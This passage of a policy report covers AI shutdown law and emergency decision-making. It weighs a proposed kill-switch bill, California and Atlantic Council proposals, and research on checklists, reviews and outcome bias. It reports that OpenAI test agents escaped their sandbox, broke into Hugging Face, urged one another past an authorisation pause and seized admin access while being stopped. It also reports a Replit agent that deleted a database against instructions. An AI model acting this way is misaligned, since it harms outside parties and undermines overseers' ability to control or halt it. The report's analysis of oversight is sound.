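- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
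- a system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This exclusion is sensible because companies deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests so they can correct it, and they would test less if every alarming result could lead to a shutdown.

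The trigger comes too late, because an incident must already have occurred. The Secretary could not act on strong evidence that a model was about to attack a power grid. The trigger is also too broad, because the last two kinds of incident require no harm. A coding agent that ignores a customer's instructions and deletes a database, as Replit's did, has arguably pursued an unintended goal. The main protection against overreaction is that the order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". For a deleted database, that might mean suspending one feature, while an agent that was copying itself to other computers could justify a full shutdown.

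A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied, which the government must then verify. A company that disobeys can be fined up to $20 million a day, so the smallest company the bill covers could owe the equivalent of a year's AI revenue after 25 days.

### How a company could challenge an order

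Suppose the Secretary orders a shutdown at noon on a Monday. The company has 48 hours, until noon on Wednesday, to ask the Secretary to reconsider. If it asks at the last moment, the Secretary has five days, until noon the following Monday, to reply. The model stays off throughout. If the Secretary does not reply by then, the request counts as refused under the bill.

Counting silence as refusal gives the government little reason to hurry, because its order stays in force. An emergency intelligence wiretap, by contrast, lapses after seven days unless a judge approves it. The rule does at least keep the company from waiting indefinitely for an answer.

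The official who issued the order reviews it first. An independent review happens only if, within 60 days of the order, the company asks the federal appeals court in Washington to review it. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision and does not specify whether the court may suspend the order in the meantime, although federal appeals courts usually can.

The Secretary must also send Congress a report that explains the determination and names the company and the actions ordered. The bill gives no deadline for this report and does not require the Secretary to publish it. An order does not expire, so a shutdown could outlast the danger unless the Secretary lifted it or a court struck it down.

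### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their usual safeguards to measure the most they could do. The models had no permission to use the internet, but they found flaws in OpenAI's systems and got online. Some then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

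OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on an improvised message board. This resembles the experiments in which agents broke rules when they could not finish a task in the permitted way. One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, and paused. Another agent then set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead.

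The agents found login credentials for Hugging Face on 10 July and broke into its servers over the next few days. They took some private data and obtained more credentials. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. It described the attack publicly on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July. The company traced the attack to its own models the next day and announced this on 21 July.

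OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents reach the internet, but the managers who dealt with a related problem in early July did not understand how serious it was.

### Would the bill have covered it?

The bill's printed text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI announced the incident, so the incident cannot have been the reason the sponsors drafted it. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) nevertheless presents the bill as a response to the incident, and Lieu's office cites the incident as a reason to pass it. The incident may have helped the sponsors win attention for the bill.

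The agents' behaviour seems to fit the definition of a loss-of-control scenario, since OpenAI did not want them to break into another company. But the bill has an exclusion for testing, and OpenAI was running a structured test when the agents escaped, so it could argue that no covered incident had occurred. The government could answer that the test ended when the agents left OpenAI's isolated environment. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment", which Hugging Face's servers were not. But it doesn't define "other structured testing", so a court could decide either way.

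Congress could fix this by adding one sentence that ends the exclusion when a system affects anyone outside the test without their permission. Congress should also state that the bill covers models a company uses only internally. OpenAI sells access to other large models, but its lawyers might argue that the Secretary has no authority over a model nobody outside the company could use.

Even with these changes, an emergency order would have come too late to help Hugging Face. OpenAI began stopping the tests on the day its alert went off, two days before the public knew that its models were involved. In an update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted researchers' access to it. The bill would still have helped afterwards, because it would have required OpenAI to preserve records for inspectors and, if an order followed,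 required the Secretary to report to Congress. To prevent the break-in, someone at OpenAI would have had to act on the signs in May.

The bill fits the Fable 5 dispute even less well, because Amazon found the jailbreak through testing and nobody has shown that it caused deaths or large losses. Yet in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), the sponsors say the bill addresses both incidents and call the government's use of export law awkward. If the sponsors want the Secretary to act when a released model has weak safeguards, the bill needs a trigger for serious risk as well as for past incidents.

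### California's recommendations

*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report released by California Governor Gavin Newsom on 18 November, recommends letting state officials halt a model if they have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people will lose control of it. According to CalMatters, officials could use this power when a company refuses to contain the problem itself.

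UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* summarises the safeguards. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it while judges considered the case. After every order, the state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update its safety guidance. This would be a proper post-event review only if a different agency issued the orders.

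The Fable 5 order would probably not have satisfied these rules. The condition about refusing to act might have been met, if Sacks's account is right. But nobody has published compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and blocking one kind of request would have been less restrictive than withdrawing the model. The rules would not have justified an order in the Hugging Face case either, because OpenAI stopped its agents once it discovered what they were doing.

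Asking the company first makes sense, since its engineers know the system best and can usually act fastest. But a company can agree to act and then do too little. A statute should let officials set a short deadline, perhaps an hour in an extreme case, and treat a lack of results by then as a refusal.

The report also recommends that developers demonstrate that they can shut their models down, and that they report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days. Faster reports would help, but a reporting deadline cannot start until the company knows about an incident, and in July OpenAI went nine days without noticing what its agents were doing at Hugging Face.

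None of this is binding yet, and the state has no such shutdown power. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January.

### A written finding and an expiry date

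The Atlantic Council, a Washington research organisation, has published a proposal that addresses two gaps in the June order. Before suspending public access to a model, the executive branch would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm. Four congressional committees would receive the finding within 48 hours. A suspension order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence.

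The proposal would also have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate models, and the export bureau could restrict one only after a written finding from the center. This would separate the people who judge the danger from those who use the power, as Rome did with its dictators. Companies may share less with the center if their disclosures can lead to a shutdown. The Atlantic Council therefore advises that the thresholds for review should not depend on what companies volunteer.

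| | June 2026 order | AI Kill Switch Act | California | Atlantic Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence | An incident has occurred | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control | Broad, ongoing harm |
| Evidence required | None stated | The Secretary's determination | Compelling evidence | Written finding |
| Limit on the action | None stated | Proportionate | Least restrictive measure | Set by public criteria |
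| When it ends | "Until further notice" | No expiry date | When the imminent danger passes | After 30 days unless renewed |
| Outside review | None required | Court, report to Congress | Court | Notice to Congress, appeal process |

A 30-day limit would not have shortened the June order, which Lutnick withdrew after 18 days. A seven-day limit, extendable only with a judge's approval, would be better for a model that millions of people use. A requirement of ongoing harm would stop the government from acting before the first attack. California's trigger is better on that point, and officials could write down a finding of imminent danger in a few hours.

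They would also need a way to grade jailbreaks. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could find it. Amazon's discovery would probably score low on the first measure, since weaker models produced the same results. Companies should not make the final decision on their own scores, but a government evaluator could use the same scale.

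### Could officials misuse the power?

In June 2026 many people suspected the government had a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier that year the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that each day proved the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. Sacks denied the order had anything to do with that dispute.

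The government never published its evidence, so outsiders cannot settle whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or an extreme form of caution about national security. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, said he could not tell. If the law required a written finding, a court could test it, though the requirement would not stop a vindictive official.

The threat of an order can also influence companies that never receive one. In June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but objected to "the government picking the customers". Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has tools to use if they don't follow the administration's voluntary review process. A right to appeal formal orders would not help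 a company that gives in before receiving one.

Lieu and Moran reply that without a clear law, the government would have to improvise. They say it needs both the authority to shut down a rogue model and a process for doing so. That is a good argument for passing some law, since the June order showed that officials will act without one, but it is less persuasive as a defence of this bill. Lieu signed the June letter that asked Lutnick what would make him lift the order, yet his own bill does not specify what would get a future order lifted.

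### Could a shutdown fail or do harm?

The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) claims that a kill switch would itself cause a disaster. CyberScoop warns only that mandatory switches will not be a simple fix. The sponsors answer that the danger is already here. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, notes that a person who did what OpenAI's agents did would have committed a felony.

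A shutdown can hurt people who depend on a model. A British member of parliament said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 before it went offline. The harm was limited because Anthropic's older models still worked. The bill requires the Secretary to consider backup systems, earlier versions of a model and the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, but does not repeat this requirement for emergency orders. It should, because an official in a hurry is likely to overlook a hospital that has no substitute for the model.

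According to the senators' letter, Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate the break-in because American models' safeguards refused too many of its requests. Shutting down a capable model can therefore take it away from defenders as well as attackers, which does more harm if the attackers can switch to another model.

A switch may also fail. On 19 July, the day OpenAI began stopping its agents, they obtained full administrator access to one of its research clusters. Agents with that much control might be able to interfere with an instruction to stop. A company also cannot recall copies of a model that someone has stolen or that it has published for download. A switch is useful in the many cases where the model still runs on the company's own computers, provided the model cannot reach the controls. Regular drills would show whether the switch works and how long a shutdown takes.

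## What separates admissible fast decisions from degraded ones

The table compares one decision from each of the eight fields with the five parts of an emergency route.

| Decision | Trigger | Who may act | Evidence still required | Limits | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving untested blood (US) | Life-threatening emergency | Physician | Name and label match | Group O red cells | Signed justification; in Seattle, managers check each form |
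| Departing from a reactor licence | Public needs protection immediately | Senior operator or a superior | No adequate permitted action is apparent | Reasonable action in that emergency | Call within an hour, report within 60 days |
| Breaking flight rules | In-flight emergency needing immediate action | Pilot in command | None stated | Only as far as the emergency requires | Airline captains report; private pilots only if asked |
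| Emergency wiretap (US) | Information needed before a court could act | Attorney General or a senior stand-in | Facts that would justify an ordinary order | Ends after 7 days without an order | Judge |
| Patriot self-defence, 2003 | Apparent missile attack on the battery | Crew | Computer's classification, no reply to a radio query | Self-defence | Military inquiries |
| Cruise car pulling over, 2023 | Collision the software rated as less serious | Software | None about where the pedestrian was | Move to the edge of the road | Regulators, relying on Cruise's account |
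| Replit agent deleting a database, 2025 | None | Nobody | None | A freeze the agent could ignore | The user found the loss |
| Order against two Claude models, 2026 | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence | Commerce Secretary | None stated | Worldwide, no end date | None required |

Most of the gaps are in the evidence standard and the review. People who design an emergency procedure probably settle who may act, and when, because the procedure can't be used until they do, whereas a missing evidence standard causes no trouble until somebody makes a mistake.

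Replit's agent is the exception, because nobody had given it authority to delete anything. Doctors and pilots usually know when they lack authority, and they can lose their careers for exceeding it. An agent faces no such penalty, so software has to enforce its limits.

### Risk, reversibility, time and frequency

Emergency decisions need a stricter evidence standard and a reviewer from outside the organisation when they put people at risk who do not share the benefit. Those people cannot object in time, and the decision-maker has less reason to look for an error that would hurt only them. For example, a Patriot crew that fires to save itself endangers the people in the aircraft, and someone whose phone the government taps by mistake gains nothing. A doctor giving untested blood to a bleeding patient can weigh risk and benefit for the same person, because the patient bears most of the risk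 and also receives the benefit. Pilots have no stated evidence standard, and private pilots may never have to explain themselves, but this is less worrying because a pilot who misjudges an emergency is usually on board.

Approval afterwards works best when someone can undo the action, which is largely possible for a wiretap but impossible for a missile launch. Many actions can be only partly undone. Anthropic's models became available again within three weeks, but its customers could not recover the lost time. Designers can often make an action easier to undo by keeping a backup that an agent cannot reach or by giving an order an expiry date. This is usually easier than improving everyone's judgement.

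The time available determines which checks are possible. A power company with several hours can ask the nuclear regulator not to enforce a rule, and a technology company with a few minutes can call the police. A crew with ten seconds can use only what somebody has already put on the screen.

Frequent use of an emergency route gives reviewers plenty of data, but it often means that the ordinary route is too narrow, as it was at the Norwegian hospital whose staff routinely overrode record permissions. When use is rare, as when reactor crews depart from their licence, staff get almost no practice and reviewers have too few cases to calculate a failure rate. Drills then have to provide both the practice and the data.

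### When a person has too little time to check

The time a person has for checking is

*s* = *T* − *d* − *a*

where *T* is the time from the first warning until it is too late, *d* is the time the warning takes to reach the person and *a* is the time the action takes to work. If the check takes longer than *s*, the person can only approve without checking or let the deadline pass.

The approver also needs information that the machine has not already used. An approver who sees only the machine's conclusion could study it for an hour and still not know whether it is right.

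In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to prevent it. They distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects a single output, from systemic oversight, in which people study many outputs and redesign the system. Their framework comes from discussions among researchers in several fields, and they have not tested whether it reduces harm. The distinction is still useful here because when *s* is too short for real-time oversight, people have to decide in advance for a whole class of situations.

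One choice they have to make is how likely the danger must be before the machine acts. Let *F* be the harm of acting when there is no danger, and *B* the net harm that acting prevents when the danger is real. The machine should act when the probability of real danger is greater than

*F* / (*F* + *B*)

For the system that pulls fighter jets away from the ground, *F* is small. If a needless recovery does a thousandth as much harm as a crash, the system should act when the chance of a crash exceeds about 0.1%. For Patriot, *F* can be the death of a friendly crew. If that is as bad as letting a missile through, the threshold is 50%. Real missiles were so rare in Iraq that more than half of Patriot's warnings could easily have been false, so it should not have fired on those warnings alone.

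Engineers can measure how often a sensor is wrong, but officials have to judge how bad one death is compared with another. They can do that far better in a meeting beforehand than a soldier can during an alarm. Whoever approves the machine's limits makes much of the decision, so a reviewer should examine that approval as well as the operator's actions.

Nobody can foresee every situation, as the accident at Three Mile Island showed. This is a good reason to leave slower emergencies to people, but people still have too little time to decide in fast ones. The machine should act alone only in conditions like those it was tested in, and people should be able to switch it off when conditions change. For example, a commander can take an air-defense battery out of automatic mode before hundreds of friendly aircraft fly home.

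### Do checklists help in a crisis?

A crisis checklist is another way to do some of the thinking beforehand. In Arriaga and colleagues' *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists* (2013), 17 operating-theatre teams from three hospitals handled 106 simulated crises, such as cardiac arrest and severe bleeding. Each team had checklists for a randomly chosen half of its scenarios and worked from memory in the others. The researchers counted how many essential steps the teams missed. One such step, according to AHRQ (2013), the US health research agency that funded the trial, is calling for help within a minute of an abnormal heart rhythm.

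Teams missed 23% of the steps from memory and 6% with a checklist. After adjustment for hospital, scenario, learning and fatigue, the risk of missing a step with a checklist was 0.28 times the risk without one (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.42). Every team did better with the checklists. If a crisis had ten essential steps and a team missed each one independently at these rates, it would complete all ten about 7% of the time from memory and 54% with a checklist.

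The benefit has varied in later trials and was smaller in two of them. Ebnali Harari, Altaweel and colleagues (2025), in *Augmented Reality in Enhancing Operating Room Crisis Checklist Adherence*, gave 24 teams a paper checklist, a checklist projected into a headset or no checklist. Sellmann, Alchab and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-based randomized trial of medical emergency cognitive aids*, studied 80 teams of mostly junior doctors in Germany, half of whom received a folder of instructions just before the simulation.

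| Trial | Steps missed without help | Steps missed with help |
|---|---|---|
| Operating theatres, 2013 | 23% | 6% |
| Operating theatres, 2025, paper | 30% | 18% |
| Operating theatres, 2025, headset | 30% | 15% |
| Junior doctors, 2022, everyone given the folder | About 60% | About 51% |
| Junior doctors, 2022, only those who used the right page | 60% | 43% |

The headset's advantage over paper was small enough to be due to chance, and anaesthetists wearing it showed signs of greater mental effort. (The abstract of the 2025 trial gives 8.32% for paper, apparently a misprint for the 18.32% in the results.)

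The German teams did not use the folder in 41 of the 120 scenarios in which they had it. Teams that used the right page may have been better organised anyway, so their results may overstate the folder's benefit. In 5 scenarios the team chose the wrong page, and Sellmann and colleagues report that these teams did worse than teams without the folder. But the scoring rules gave zero points for using the wrong page, so the trial can't show how much harm the wrong page did. The danger is still real, because a team that misreads a heart rhythm may then follow the wrong instructions with more confidence. The crew of Flight 1549 also had to use a checklist written for a different emergency.

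Nearly all the evidence comes from simulations. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams*, a plan for a study with real patients, explains that medical emergencies are too unexpected and infrequent to study easily in any other way. It cites a trial on a simulated surgical ward in which a similar aid cut missed steps from 33% to 10%. The results consistently point in the same direction, so checklists very likely help people remember steps. It is less certain that they save lives, because a mannequin cannot show whether a patient would have survived. A hospital that buys checklists without practising with them should expect results closer to the German ones.

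### Do people learn from reviews?

In an *after-action review*, people discuss what they expected to happen, what happened and what they should do differently. According to Muñoz (2022), a meta-analysis by Keiser and Arthur found that these reviews improved results by an average of 0.79 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who had a review would do better than about 79% of people who had none. An earlier meta-analysis found a 25% improvement in performance.

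According to QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews*, a research summary for child welfare agencies, the outcomes behind this large average effect included satisfaction and confidence as well as knowledge, teamwork and performance. The effect needs careful reading because someone can leave a review feeling more confident without having become any better at the job. Most of the rigorous studies also took place in training, where people soon repeat a similar task, whereas a crew that faces one real emergency in ten years has much longer to forget what it learned.

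The summary finds that reviews work particularly well when people can consult a video or other objective record, while how structured they are seems not to matter. Reviews of a team's performance work better when the team leads them itself. A team can therefore hold its own discussion to learn, but someone who did not make the decision still needs to judge separately whether the team had good reason to use the emergency route. The research on after-action reviews supports the team discussion much more than it supports the outside review.

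A review also does not guarantee that anything changes. Brennan and Abimbola (2024), in *A conceptual learning analysis of paired after action and intra action reviews*, searched a World Health Organization website for reviews of health emergencies that had a comparable follow-up report. They found three pairs, from Nigeria, Botswana and South Sudan. Governments may have followed up in other ways without publishing the results, but outsiders usually cannot check whether one review led to a better response the next time.

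### Knowing how it ended

Reviewers usually know how an emergency ended, and this can distort their judgement in two ways. *Hindsight bias* makes the result seem more predictable than it was. *Outcome bias* makes a decision seem better or worse because of its result, even when the reviewer knows exactly what the chances were.

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003) reprints the classic 1975 study of hindsight. Students in Jerusalem read a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated the chances of four possible endings. Those who were not told the ending gave the British a 33.8% chance of winning, while those who were told that the British had won put it at 57.2%. Across four stories and several groups of students, reporting an ending raised its estimated probability by an average of 10.8 percentage points, whether or not the ending was true.

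The ending also changed which facts seemed important. In another group, students who read that the British had won gave more weight to the fact that British officers had learned caution from their defeats. An investigator could likewise give more weight to a warning light that seemed like one of many before the accident.

Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists a successful one from 2021 with 890 participants and unsuccessful ones from 2024 and 2025. The effect may be weaker or less reliable than it appeared in the original experiment.

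The evidence for outcome bias is stronger. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate a doctor's decision to operate on a 55-year-old man with heart disease. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. On a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Each student rated both versions, and some remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably reduced the difference.

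*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The effect was larger, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, and appeared even among people who said the outcome should not count.

Telling reviewers to ignore the result is therefore unlikely to be enough. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know the ending, and they still overestimated what they would have known. A safer method is to show the reviewer the record up to the moment of decision, have them write down a judgement, and only then reveal what happened. This is impossible for a famous accident, because the reviewer already knows the outcome, but most uses of an emergency route are not reported in the news.

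If nobody recorded what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision, as Baron and Hershey accept. A good record made at the time makes it less necessary to judge the decision by its result. Baron and Hershey also observe that people rarely set up an inquiry into a decision that turned out well. An organisation that investigates only disasters will miss careless decisions that happened to do no harm, so it should also review a random sample of its successes.

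### How far back may a reviewer look?

A reviewer also has to decide how far back to look. The US Supreme Court answered this question for claims that police used too much force in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025). In April 2016 Roberto Felix, a police officer near Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes because the car Barnes was driving had unpaid tolls. When Barnes began to drive away, Felix jumped onto the door sill, and two seconds later he fired the first of two shots into the car. Barnes stopped the car but died soon afterwards.

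Lower courts considered only those two seconds. The shooting was lawful under their "moment-of-threat" rule because Felix was clinging to a moving car and could reasonably have feared for his life. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court in the case, said that it and three other appeals courts had used this kind of test.

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the rule in May 2025. It held that a court must consider all the relevant circumstances, an inquiry that "has no time limit". The final moment will often matter most, but earlier events can change how a reasonable officer would have understood it, in either side's favour. In an earlier case, the Court had excused officers who shot a driver when his car had almost stopped, partly because he had just led them on a dangerous chase lasting more than five minutes.

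The ruling allows reviewers to look further back, but they must still judge the officer on what he knew at the time. Four justices warned about hindsight and pointed out that letting a driver go, chasing him, shooting at his tyres and holding on to his car are all dangerous. Their concern about chases is reasonable, since chases reportedly killed more than 500 bystanders between 2017 and 2022. But Barnes had unpaid tolls, and the police had his registration number, so letting him go and looking for him later deserved serious consideration.

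The wider view did not change the result for Felix. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Backs Officer in Deadly Force Case Using New Test* (2025) reports that in September the appeals court again found that he had acted reasonably. 600 Camp's *Qualified Immunity, On Remand* (2025), a legal blog post, explains that the court considered Barnes's refusal to obey commands and his attempt to drive off on a busy freeway. Judge Patrick Higginbotham wrote the opinion. In 2024, when the old rule still bound him, he had written that the wider test would make the shooting unreasonable. His opposite conclusions under the same test show how much it leaves to the judge. In February 2026, a *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asked the Supreme Court to review the new ruling.

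The Court also left open whether it matters that an officer helped to create the danger, as Felix arguably did by stepping onto the car. Someone reviewing an organisation should answer that question. A reviewer who looked only at the Patriot crew's last ten seconds would see a missile symbol and an unanswered query. The reviewer would have to go back a few weeks to learn that nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler query. The crew may have acted reasonably on what it knew, even though the people who sent it out without those codes did not.

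### Questions for an assessor

These questions apply to a single decision or to a procedure that an organisation plans to use.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Was there an emergency, and did the organisation cause the rush? | Readings from the time, and a timeline that starts well before the alarm |
| Did this person or system already have the authority to act? | A dated rule, the duty roster and the system's permissions |
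| What did they have to establish first, and did they? | The written standard, and a record of what they saw |
| Could they realistically have refused? | How long the check takes in drills, and how often people reject deliberate errors |
| Did the limits hold, and could someone undo the action? | An attempt to exceed the limits in a test, and the time needed to restore things |
| Who would a mistake hurt, and who considered them beforehand? | Estimates of harm for each group, and records of who took part in the planning |
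| Who reviews the decision, and what happens next? | Records the decision-maker cannot edit, and changes that followed earlier reviews |

An assessor should not add up the answers, because a clear emergency cannot make up for missing authority. A bad answer may also be the fault of someone other than the person who made the decision. For example, if an operator had no realistic chance to refuse, the decision is degraded, but the manager who designed the job deserves most of the blame.

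Organisations will find the question about refusing the hardest to answer honestly. Including deliberately false recommendations in drills can help, but small tests provide little evidence. If operators reject all 20 false recommendations in a drill, the assessor can be 95% confident only that they would accept fewer than about 14% of similar ones.

### An invented example: 90 seconds to cut the power

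In this invented example, one of the two main power lines into a city fails on a hot evening. The other is overloaded and will switch itself off in 90 seconds. If it does, 600,000 homes will lose power for six hours. An AI system advises the operator on duty to prevent this by cutting power to a district of 40,000 homes for an hour.

The cut would mean 40,000 home-hours without electricity, and the blackout 3.6 million. By home-hours alone, the cut is worthwhile if the chance of a blackout is greater than 1 in 90. But in this count, an hour without a ventilator has the same weight as an hour without television, so someone has to decide beforehand which homes the system may disconnect.

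Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, simulated a similar problem with power cuts. A program that minimised cost cut 76.5 megawatt-hours in a day, including 49.7 from customers with medical or accessibility needs. Under a fallback with a fairness limit and reserved circuits, those customers lost 14.2 megawatt-hours, and the total cut stayed the same. The data were artificial and the original program put these customers at a disadvantage by design, so a real city might gain much less. The simulation does show that planners can sometimes protect vulnerable people without cutting more power overall.

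In the admissible version, the company and the city agreed in the spring on a list of districts that operators may cut off. They left out districts with hospitals and gave batteries to people who use medical equipment at home. The warning takes 5 seconds to reach the operator and the switches take 5 seconds to work, which leaves the operator 80 seconds to decide. The operator checks a line meter that the AI system does not use, then confirms that the district is on the list. In drills this takes about 35 seconds and has never taken more than 60. If the operator doesn't answer in time, the system makes the cut only if the meter confirms the overload and the district is on the list.

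In the degraded version, the screen shows the name of the district, the words "97% confidence" and a button marked "Approve". The operator can check the line only by phoning an engineer, which takes six minutes. The AI system may choose any district. The operator has approved all 212 of its previous recommendations.

Suppose that in both versions the operator approves the cut after 50 seconds and the city keeps its power.

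| Question | Admissible version | Degraded version |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency? | Yes, the line was overloaded | The same |
| Authority? | Yes, the rules name the operator on duty | The same |
| Evidence? | Separate meter and approved list | The AI system's own confidence |
| Chance to refuse? | 80 seconds for a 35-second check | 80 seconds for a six-minute check |
| Limits? | Listed districts, power back after an hour | Any district, no end time |
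| People at risk? | Hospitals excluded, batteries supplied | Nobody considered them |
| Review? | An outsider sees the full record within a week | A manager looks at the log if someone complains |

An inspector who asked only whether there was an emergency and whether an authorised person approved the cut would pass both versions. The two versions differ on the other five questions, all of which the company could have settled months before the line failed. If it could not give the operator a separate meter, it would do better to remove the button, let the system act alone within agreed limits and hold the managers who approved those limits responsible.

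Suppose that in the admissible version a battery fails and a man who depends on a ventilator dies, while in the degraded version nobody is harmed. Outcome bias would lead many reviewers to criticise the careful operator, who still decided well, and ignore the other one. The company should find out why the battery failed and test the other batteries. It should also investigate the degraded decision, even though nobody has complained.
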